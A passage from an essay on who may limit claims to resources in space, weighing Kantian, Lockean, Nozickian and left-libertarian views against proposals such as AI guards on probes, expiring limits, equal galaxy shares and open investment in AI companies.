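No global body has everyone's consent to make and enforce the rule. Governments could agree to such a body on their citizens' behalf, but many of them rule without fair elections, and none can speak for people born centuries from now. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gave the other major powers parts of Canada and gave England the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. We would not feel bound by that treaty, because those governments did not represent us and had no idea what they were giving up. The essay uses the example to argue against early claims to space, but the same objection applies equally to an early limit that nobody could later change.

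Leading companies might also write the rules to hamper their rivals. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual result, because a few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule while each customer loses only a little. From 1938 to 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it never admitted a new major carrier. Suppose one company holds 15 per cent of the asteroids and nine rivals hold 1 per cent each. A freeze on new claims would protect the leader's position, though it would look like a limit on the leader.

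Regulatory capture can also loosen a limit. An opinion article in Common Dreams accuses the FCC of being captured over the SpaceX licence, noting that Elon Musk is a close ally of the president and a major donor. Those ties give the agency a motive to favour SpaceX but do not prove capture, and the FCC deferred part of what SpaceX wanted.

Emergency limits often outlast the emergency. Britain's prime minister Robert Peel brought back the income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually. The libertarian economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. Some measures do end, as Britain's wartime food rationing did in 1954. But no event like a peace treaty would mark the end of a company's lead in space, so a limit would need to expire on a set date unless the parties renewed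 it. Even then, renewal can become routine, as it has with the income tax.

These are good reasons to keep an enforcer weak and its powers narrow, but poorer reasons to leave claims unlimited. The owner of an asteroid also needs somebody to keep rivals away, and will do it alone if no public body does.

### Kant on why a claim needs a public authority

Kant's *Science of Right* (1797) divides the acquisition of an unowned thing into three elements. The claimant takes control of it, declares that it is theirs, and appropriates it through a common will that obliges everyone to respect the claim. A company can do the first two by itself. Kant thought that cultivating land was only a sign of possession, and that signs that took less effort would do. He held that people could take as much land as they could defend, and gave the range of a coastal cannon as an example. An AI-enabled actor might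 be able to defend an enormous region, so Kant's account has to rely on the common will to limit its claim.

Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains why no single party can supply that will. Suppose an American company and a Chinese one both want ice from the same lunar crater.

- **Authority.** The American company's claim would give the Chinese company a new duty to keep out. Buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for is different, because they already had a duty to leave it alone. A proviso does not solve the problem. Leaving plenty of ice elsewhere makes the duty less burdensome but does not explain how one company could impose it. Only a legislature acting for both could authorise the claim.
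- **Assurance.** If the Chinese company keeps out without any assurance that the Americans will respect its own sites, it lets itself be used for their purposes. Both need an executive that protects each from the other.
- **Boundaries.** The two may honestly disagree about whether the American company has acquired the crater or only its pit. Neither has to accept the other's judgement, so they need a court.

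Until such institutions exist, property is only *provisional*. On Ripstein's reading, the holder may use force to defend what they physically possess, because nobody could take it without interfering with their person. Miners could therefore defend the ice in their hands, but if they left the crater for a year, they would have no right to force out whoever moved in.

Ripstein, interpreting Kant, argues that a public authority may not prohibit all acquisition, since people need things of their own to pursue their purposes. But it may restrict acquisition, for instance by setting aside reserves for future generations. Some limit on claims to asteroids would clearly be compatible with this view.

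Kant's argument also depends on people being unable to avoid one another. He observed that on an infinite plain people could have scattered so widely that they never had to form a community, but that they cannot do this on a globe. Actors who want to use the lunar south pole or the best orbits cannot avoid one another either. Two small companies on asteroids millions of kilometres apart can do so more easily, at least until their machines start to spread.

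### Locke's reply, and the missing world state

Locke thought that people own things, and may defend them, before any government exists. He acknowledged that life without government lacks settled law, an impartial judge and reliable enforcement. But he regarded these gaps as practical problems that lead people to set up governments to protect property they already have.

Locke's modern defender van der Vossen asks Kantians whether a provisional title obliges other people. If it does, then somebody can bind others without a state, as Locke said. If it does not, van der Vossen's objection about crops in failed states stands. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* disputes van der Vossen's own account, on which appropriation only triggers a duty that others already had. It argues that appropriation creates a new duty, as shown by the way people's practical requirements vary across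 possible cases. Even so, failed states are a hard case for Kantians. Ripstein holds that people who feud over goods outside a legal order do wrong by staying outside it, but do not wrong each other. Most of us think that raiders who take a family's harvest wrong that family. That intuition is much weaker when the claimant is a company that has left a beacon on an asteroid.

A Kantian also faces the problem that no world state exists. Kant wrote that acquisition would remain provisional unless the original contract included the whole human race. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* quotes a passage in which he says that what states acquire through war is also provisional until they form a universal union. Yet *Kant's theory of peace* reports that in the 1790s he began to defend a league without coercive powers, while keeping the stronger federation as an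 ideal. In *Kant's Concept of International Law*, Capps and Rivers (2011) likewise read him as describing a loose confederation that cannot coerce its members.

If Kant is right, no title in space can be fully binding for the foreseeable future, and neither can a cap that some states impose on the rest, because a coalition's will is also one-sided. Kant did allow people to compel others they cannot avoid to join them under a common system of law. But he condemned colonists who used force or deceptive purchases to found such a union with the peoples they had chosen to settle among, calling this "making a good end justify any means". Powerful states could therefore press a rival at the lunar pole to accept a common court, but they could not appoint themselves as that court.

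### From Nozick's protection firms to a global enforcer

Nozick tried to show that a state could arise without anybody's agreement to set one up and without violating anybody's rights. The argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* runs roughly as follows:

1. People without a state may defend their rights, punish violators and collect compensation. Doing this alone leads to feuds, so they pay firms to do it for them.
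2. When clients of different firms quarrel, the firms may fight. If one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they eventually accept a common judge. One firm or federation ends up protecting nearly everyone in an area.
3. A few independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant firm may stop them from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, which might hurt the innocent. Anyone has this right, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to exercise it everywhere.
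4. The ban leaves the independents less able to protect themselves, so the firm must compensate them, as with the man whom others stop from driving. The cheapest way is to protect them against its own clients.

The result is a *minimal state*, which has a near-monopoly on force and protects everyone in its territory. The compensation can be small. If an independent used to spend 6 a year on self-defence and basic protection costs 10, the firm owes only the remaining 4.

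The same steps could lead to an enforcer in space. On Earth, states resemble firms that have divided the territory. At the lunar south pole, American and Chinese crews would work side by side, and if neither country could drive the other out, both would have reason to accept a common judge. The resulting federation could enforce the Lockean proviso because a claim that breaches Nozick's version of it creates no title. The federation would refuse to evict latecomers from a site claimed in breach of the proviso and would defend them if the claimant attacked. It would also have to protect outsiders whom it had stopped from enforcing their own claims.

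One of Nozick's firms would have only the rights that individuals already held, so it could not impose a cap merely because its members thought one wise. It could collect Steiner's charge only if Steiner is right that everyone has an enforceable claim to an equal share, which Nozick would deny.

A more serious difficulty is that the strongest firm might be the claimant. Nozick's steps describe how power becomes concentrated, and an AI-enabled actor with the best machines could win every fight and then judge complaints about its own asteroids. Something similar happened when the East India Company, which began as a trading firm, came to rule much of India. Nozick requires the dominant firm to respect rights, but the firm itself judges whether it has done so. His argument therefore works much better when the parties are evenly matched than when one is far ahead.

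Rothbard objected that no actual state arose the way Nozick described, so none can claim his justification. The objection applies equally to an enforcer that existing governments create by treaty. Nozick may have shown that a global enforcer could exist without violating rights, but the people who build one would still have to show that it violates no rights.

### An AI on every interstellar probe

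Nozick called the minimal state a nightwatchman. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published on 26 August, proposes to give the job to AI. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent system that stayed more powerful than anyone else in the colony it helped to found. It would enforce a narrow code with three main prohibitions:

- taking resources that belong to others
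- creating suffering on an astronomical scale
- doing anything that might destroy the universe, such as triggering a collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light.

To keep control, the system would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligence. It would stop a probe from leaving if the probe carried no copy of the system or if its departure broke rules against wasteful races like the one Hanson modelled. Otherwise, the inhabitants would govern themselves. The proposal rejects the hope that space offers an "escape from world politics", a phrase Forethought quotes from the investor Peter Thiel.

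The guard has to be local because punishment from a distance would come too late. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light-years away, so if settlers there seized a neighbour's resources, the news would take more than four years to reach us and a response at least as long to arrive. If their machines doubled in number every year, they would by then have more than 300 times as many. Between galaxies, the delay would be millions of years. Forethought adds that nearby settlements might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than pay for somebody else's war. Punishment would also be impossible if the crime destroyed everything.

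The guards would also have to be extremely reliable. If a billion star systems each had one chance in a million of going wrong, we should expect a thousand failures. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across the whole future to be well below one, and acknowledges that nobody can build such a system today.

It concedes several drawbacks. A bad code might become permanent, but if the code were easy to change, dangerous people might rewrite it. If all the guards were identical, one bug could endanger every colony, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site, which would reduce people's freedom and privacy. Forethought would not trust any current government with such power. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow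 code.

That is the right condition, but meeting it would not be enough. A guard that could not depart from its code would have no power to interfere at will, so the power to dominate would belong to whoever could change the code. Forethought suggests updating it by vote but leaves open who would vote. Some of the prohibitions are also hard to define. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a related plan, the plan's supplement on space admits that advanced AI might need to think carefully about even the exact limits of torture and slavery. A rule against taking what belongs to others also presupposes an answer to how space should be divided. If one company had claimed most of the galaxy, guards that followed the rule perfectly would protect that company's title.

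Timing is also a problem. Forethought thinks the rule must be in force before anyone launches a probe that could win a race or do universal harm, because a guard sent later might never catch up. But this would leave the Moon and the asteroids uncovered. The earlier night-watchman essay proposes one worldwide system to keep the peace and block premature claims to space. The major powers would have to agree on its duties, and any change would need a consensus among the major powers at the time. If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each might build one to watch the other. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if war is no longer possible, negotiations depend heavily on what happens when they fail. On Earth, people would keep what they own, but unclaimed resources have no obvious default.

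### Treaties, national law and mutual recognition

Governments already have more ordinary ways to limit claims.

| Arrangement | Who consents | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments that join | Strong members shape the terms or leave |
| National law on a state's own firms | At best, that country's voters | Capture, or firms moving to laxer countries |
| Mutual recognition of claims | Governments in the group | Members share out the best sites among themselves |

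A treaty can have the widest consent, but that consent may mean little when the parties are very unequal. The *AI 2040* plan would let a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decide which ways of training AI are unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is just a well-informed use of force, whereas real agreements restrict what the strong may bargain over. A new treaty also looks unlikely for now. Pace (2023), in *Global Space Futures 2050*, cites worsening relations with China and Russia. ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law* reports that after setbacks at the United Nations, the United States turned to agreements outside it and China turned to joint projects. Even the existing Outer Space Treaty is easy to leave, since any party may withdraw on a year's notice.

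Courts and police can enforce national law, and the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to supervise their companies. Voters can also repeal a national law, and a bad one leaves companies in other countries free. But governments may compete to attract the industry, as some do by offering lax rules to shipowners. Stimson Center's *The Booming Wild West Space Economy Faces a Rules Deficit* notes that several governments have followed the United States in letting companies exploit space resources. A government is also least likely to restrict a company whose lead strengthens the country.

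Under mutual recognition, each government respects claims that the others have licensed. The United States and seven allies tried this for the seabed in 1984, when they agreed not to license mining in overlapping areas. Many developing countries and the Soviet Union rejected the arrangement, so it could settle disputes among its members but could not give a miner a title that the rest of the world respected.

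Such a group could still make recognition conditional, agreeing to protect a claim only if the claimant had paid a charge or stayed below a cap. A claimant who refused could keep working the site but would get no help in keeping others out. A group that only withholds help has less power to abuse than an enforcer that sends in troops. A follower of Rothbard would also find this approach harder to condemn, because refusing to defend someone's property is not aggression. But the condition would have little effect on an actor that could defend its sites without help.

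### What binds a state that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The main exception is *customary law*, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Custom can bind a state that never signed anything, unless it objected persistently while the rule was forming. Courts do not readily recognize such rules. In 1969 the International Court of Justice voted 11 to 6 to reject an argument by Denmark and the Netherlands that a treaty's method of dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty.

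There is a good case that the ban on claiming territory in space is customary international law. The UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously in 1963, before the Outer Space Treaty. In 1976 eight equatorial countries, some of them outside the treaty, claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their land, and other states did not accept the claims. The Moon Agreement's rules on sharing have no comparable support. A state that never signed the Outer Space Treaty is therefore probably barred from annexing the Moon, but a new cap or charge would not bind it.

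A state that refuses a limit because it never agreed to it faces the moral objection that other countries never agreed to its companies' titles either. If the state answers that these titles rest on natural rights, which need no agreement, then any proviso on those rights needs no agreement either. A coalition could therefore enforce that proviso without the state's signature, but would need its consent to enforce anything stricter. The two sides would still disagree about which proviso is correct.

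Trade restrictions can induce states to join an agreement when the law cannot compel them to. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it, and every country eventually joined. Parties to an agreement on space could similarly refuse to import metal from sites that broke its rules. A libertarian would object to a government stopping its citizens from buying the metal, unless the seller had no good title to it. An import ban would also put pressure on the claimant only while it still needed customers on Earth.

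## Which rules meet which objections

A claimant that still needs customers on Earth is easier to restrain than one that doesn't, so governments have a reason to agree on limits early. But an early agreement may be bad, because nobody yet knows what people will want from space or who will get there. Some proposals would therefore postpone the largest claims. Others would charge for them or promise everyone a share in advance.

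### Putting off the largest claims

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine that the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Governments might have to decide at a similar pace who owns resources in space, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing the legal framework now.

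In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists limits that governments could adopt before they know what the permanent rules should be. They could cap the resources anyone may own or use, or require claimants to get several governments' approval first. The limits could cover satellites in orbit, the rest of the solar system, or only what lies beyond it. He suggests that new space laws include a clause making any journey out of the solar system, or any claim beyond it, conditional on international agreement. He expects little resistance to such a clause, and thinks governments ignore the subject because they consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. But a government that never took the clause seriously might also repeal it as soon as it became a burden.

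Waiting to claim distant resources would lose very little of them. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable matter out of reach each year, so a 20-year wait would lose about one part in 250 million. Delaying an asteroid mine by 20 years, by contrast, would cut its present value from 180 to 68 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore strong for other galaxies but weak for asteroids, unless early claims to asteroids would let somebody dominate everyone else.

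Governments would have to define the trigger for such limits carefully. MacAskill suggests two triggers: the start of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the growth of the space economy to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The space economy may reach that size soon. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued it at $613 billion in 2024, already more than half of 1 per cent of world output. But much of that came from services such as satellite television and navigation, which have nothing to do with claiming asteroids. The mass of material that companies extract in space would be a better measure.

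MacAskill also wants major new laws to lapse unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. These came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. He adds that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years, since 20 years might bring far more change than legislators expected.

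A limit might expire just when one actor was far ahead and had no reason to renew it. If the limit instead stayed in force until everyone agreed on a replacement, any party that liked the delay could block the replacement forever. Governments could avoid both problems by naming a fallback in advance, such as equal shares for everyone, which would apply if they could not agree on anything else.

### Lowe's plots on the Moon

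Rebecca Lowe's plan for the Moon needs no delay, because claims would be temporary from the start. She set it out in *Space Invaders* (2022), a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank.

Using the rent to help newcomers compete is a better answer to domination than to inequality. If the money helped five new companies reach the Moon, settlers could choose among more suppliers, as Taylor recommends. But a farmer in Ethiopia might receive nothing, whereas Steiner's fund would pay her the same as everyone else. Lowe's rebates for uses that meet urgent needs require somebody to judge which needs are urgent, and companies would lobby whoever decided. Lowe's plan would also need a cap on each company's plots, because rent alone would not stop a company with a long lead from taking every plot cheaply while nobody else could bid.

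### A claim for everyone in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence and to delay it until 2040. It discusses space in an epilogue and a supplement. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried policymakers in Washington would find an auction to decide how many galaxies each party gets too strange.

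In the epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone receives a claim to some of the resources in space. A commenter put each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything people could ever reach, which is two galaxies each if about 20 billion are within reach. People may sell their claims for assets on Earth. *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on, and reserving a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. It opposes having governments divide space according to bargaining power, because people would then spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for position instead of reducing the risks.

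The paper accepts that wealthy people might end up controlling much of space by buying other people's claims. How much they could buy depends on the price. Suppose the world's wealth is $500 trillion and rich buyers would spend a tenth of it, or $50 trillion. At $25,000 a galaxy, they could buy 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of the total. At $2,500, they could buy all of them. The commenter doubted that Earth had enough money for more than a small minority of people to sell. That is plausible at the higher price but not at the lower one.

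A waiting period would help if it gave people time to learn what their claims were worth. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. But many Russians sold because they were poor. In the *AI 2040* scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, governments pay everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Hardly anyone with that income would need to sell a galaxy for $2,500, though some might not care enough about galaxies to wait for a higher price.

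### Whether people may sell their shares

Critics of the plan object that free sale would make today's inequality permanent. They argue that people could eventually use a galaxy's energy to extend their lives, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. A longer life may keep adding to its owner's happiness, unlike a larger house, which soon stops adding much. The critics also fear that people who expect the distribution of wealth to become fixed soon will take reckless risks to get rich first.

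They would make the shares *inalienable*, so people could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law similarly stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits.

A libertarian will answer that a ban on sale also restricts owners. Nozick made the general point with an example about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with whatever share of wealth you consider fair, and a million people each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. If the people were entitled to their money, they were entitled to give it to him, so it is hard to see what is unjust about the result. To keep shares equal, the state would have to continually forbid exchanges that both sides want. Similarly, an old woman with no interest in the distant future might gladly sell her two galaxies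 for $50,000, and a libertarian will ask why she should be forbidden to do so if they are really hers.

One reply is that the ban on selling could be a condition of receiving the galaxies, much as Otsuka's farmer bought her land on condition that she feed the hungry. The woman would then never have owned galaxies she could sell, so the ban would take nothing from her. But she would still be better off if she could sell them, and a libertarian can fairly ask whom the sale would harm.

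The people most likely to be harmed are those who would have to live under a buyer who owned too much. Someone who bought most of the reachable galaxies might gain power over nearly everybody, whereas Chamberlain's fans gave him only money. Even Nozick would not let people combine purchases into a holding that breached his proviso. A limit on buyers would therefore meet much of the critics' concern while restricting sellers less. If nobody could hold more than 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies, there would always be at least a million owners, and the woman could still sell hers.

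A ban on sale also affects owners of asteroids and owners of galaxies differently. Someone who cannot sell their share of an asteroid could still lease it to a mining company for a few years at a time. But the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody could receive income from it for at least 2.5 million years. Unless people come to live that long, an owner who cannot sell a galaxy gets no use out of it.

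The critics also propose leaving most of space unallocated. They would first divide only what lies within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then allocate each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a later competition or public process. The first allocation would include less than a thousandth of the stars in our galaxy, so this is much more cautious than giving out a tenth of everything now. People could also correct mistakes between rounds.

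How much one company can end up with depends on how people allocate the later rounds. Suppose it gets 60 per cent of the first tenth, which is 6 per cent of the total. If the later rounds are auctions, it could use its growing wealth to win 60 per cent of each and end up with 60 per cent of the total. If they instead give equal shares to everyone alive, the company keeps little more than its original 6 per cent. Equal shares would encourage people to copy themselves before each round. The critics suggest counting all of a person's copies as one claimant, but copies that had lived separate lives for a century would have a good case for their own shares.

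### Deals before anyone knows the winner

Equal shares require broad agreement, but two rivals could share resources without it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share some resources while neither knows which would otherwise dominate.

Suppose America has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 100 units of resources, China has a 20 per cent chance, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that each country values resources at the square root of their amount, so that four times as much is only twice as good. Without a deal, America's prospects are worth 0.8 × √100 = 8, and China's are worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. America would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 64 units, because √64 = 8, and China would prefer any above 4, because √4 = 2. So any split that gives America between 64 and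 96 units makes both better off.

Once America has won, it has no selfish reason to accept less than 100 units. Even before then, it becomes less willing to share as it grows more certain of winning. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would give up as much as 36 units, but with a 99 per cent chance, at most 2. This is a strong argument for negotiating early, but it depends on extra resources mattering less to those who already have many. A government or philanthropist who thought twice the resources would do twice the good would gain nothing from certainty.

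The outcome of competition between the United States and China still looks uncertain enough for a deal. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. It also considers whether an American lead in space could make up for a possible Chinese lead in industry on Earth.

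The two governments have recently taken different public positions. In October, China called for equitable access to space for all states and opposed any state using its domestic law to put up barriers against others, according to Global Times' *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026). On 3 November, President Trump proclaimed that Americans have a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026). The proclamation introduced no new policy and also called space the "province of all humans", so it does not rule out a bargain.

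Individuals could make similar deals. In Forethought's scenario, risk-tolerant people insure the wealth of more cautious people. A programmer who fears that AI will make her skills worthless might promise part of her income if she prospers in return for support if she doesn't. Others might trade to gain more influence in the futures where they think the moral stakes are highest.

A strict libertarian should like these deals, because they need no theory of fair shares and bind only those who accept them. That also means a deal between two governments could not oblige a third country to respect their claims. Each government would only be promising not to take more than its agreed part. The hardest problem is keeping the winner to that promise. Forethought relies on repeated rounds of growth, AI systems that help their owners bind themselves, and enforcement by third parties. These might work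 if the loser could still withhold something the winner wanted, but they would be much weaker against an actor that needed nothing from anyone else.

People could also sign away far more than they understood, as governments did in the imaginary treaty of 1700 that gave England the galaxy. The programmer's insurance is much safer if the law limits how much of her future income she may sell and lets her renegotiate after some years. Deals between countries also need a review date and should not cover resources that third countries could reasonably expect to use.

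### Buying shares in the AI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the companies developing the most advanced AI let people and governments all over the world buy their shares. He compares this with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project and with international projects like Intelsat. He intends the proposal mainly for the next stage of AI development, not as a permanent arrangement.

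The obvious objection is that only people with money can buy shares. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. If everyone invested the same fraction of their wealth, that half would own about 2 per cent of the company. Governments could narrow the gap by buying shares for their citizens. If governments divided 20 per cent of the shares equally among everyone, and people bought the rest in proportion to their wealth, the poorest half would own 11.6 per cent.

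A right-libertarian would not object to a company choosing to sell its shares widely, but would object to a law that forced it to. Wide share ownership also spreads income more than power, because shareholders with a majority of the votes could still cut off a country whose citizens held a few per cent. And it places no limit on what the company may claim. Some people expect to exchange shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies, a view that *on owning galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination. If they were right, shareholders would own space, and everyone else would need another rule to protect them.

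### The rules against the tests

These proposals combine several kinds of rule, so the table assesses each kind separately. The columns for the strict libertarian and Nozick show whether a rule respects the claimant's rights. The columns for left-libertarianism, global justice and non-domination show whether it does enough for everyone else.

| Rule | Strict libertarian | Nozick | Left-libertarian | Global justice | Non-domination |
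|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ownership | No | No | If it also limits use | No | If it also limits use |
| Delay that expires | No | If the danger is grave | No | No | If rivals catch up |
| Cap on each claimant | No | If the danger is grave | No | No | If the owners compete |
| Rent charge | As a fee for protection | If lost chances count | Yes | If poor people receive it | No |
| Equal tradable shares | No | If lost chances count | If later people get shares | If sellers get a good price | If nobody can buy control |
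| Equal inalienable shares | No | If lost chances count | Disputed | If shares soon earn income | Yes |
| Staged release | No | If it follows rivals' progress | If each round is equal | If poor people share in later rounds | If early winners cannot keep winning |

A strict libertarian rejects almost all of these rules except the requirement that claimants use what they claim. Equal shares of any kind are unacceptable on this view because they would give titles to people who had never worked on an asteroid. A strict libertarian could accept a rent charge only as payment for having governments recognise and defend a claim.

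Nozick would reject a general ban, since it would forbid even claims that leave nobody worse off. He could accept a delay or a cap as a precaution, but only against grave and irreversible violations of rights, and only if claimants who lost by it were compensated. A charge or equal shares could count as compensation for people's lost chances to acquire things, which the stringent requirement protects but Nozick's own condition does not. Inalienable shares would have to be worth as much to people as the chances they lost, which is doubtful if the share is a galaxy that nobody can sell. Staged release fits his example of a remote discovery if each stage opens around when others could have arrived.

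A left-libertarian would accept a ban on ownership only if it also limited use, because a company could otherwise remove all the ice from a crater without owning the crater. Delays and caps are not enough by themselves. A company just below a 20 per cent cap would still have far more than an equal share and would owe nothing for it. Tradable shares satisfy the left-libertarian test for those who receive them, but people born later would get nothing unless a further round included them. Staged release could solve this by giving equal shares to everyone alive at each round. Left-libertarians could disagree about inalienable shares. Steiner wants people to decide for themselves how quickly to spend their share. A ban on sale would prevent this, but it would also stop one generation from selling what the next could use.

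The global-justice column shows whether a rule would bring real benefits to poor people in countries without rockets. Bans, delays and caps would raise no money for them. A rent charge would, but corrupt governments might keep the money unless the fund paid people directly, as Pogge suggests. Tradable shares would help people who sold at a good price, but would do much less for those who sold before they knew what their shares were worth. Inalienable shares in asteroids could provide a steady income, but if only one company had the machines to mine them, it could insist on a low rent. Reserving sites for later rounds might do little for poor people if foreign companies ended up with most of the profit, as may happen with the reserved sites on the seabed.

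A rent charge alone would not satisfy a republican, because a company could pay it every year and still control everyone's energy. Nor would a ban on ownership if it left the strongest actor free to use everything. A delay helps only if rivals catch up before it ends, and a cap helps only if the owners below it compete instead of agreeing on prices or embargoes. Tradable shares need a limit on how much each buyer may hold, but inalienable shares do not, as long as somebody can enforce the ban on sale. Staged release would protect people if the later rounds went to new owners, but if the rounds were auctions, the company that won the first could finance its bids for all the others.
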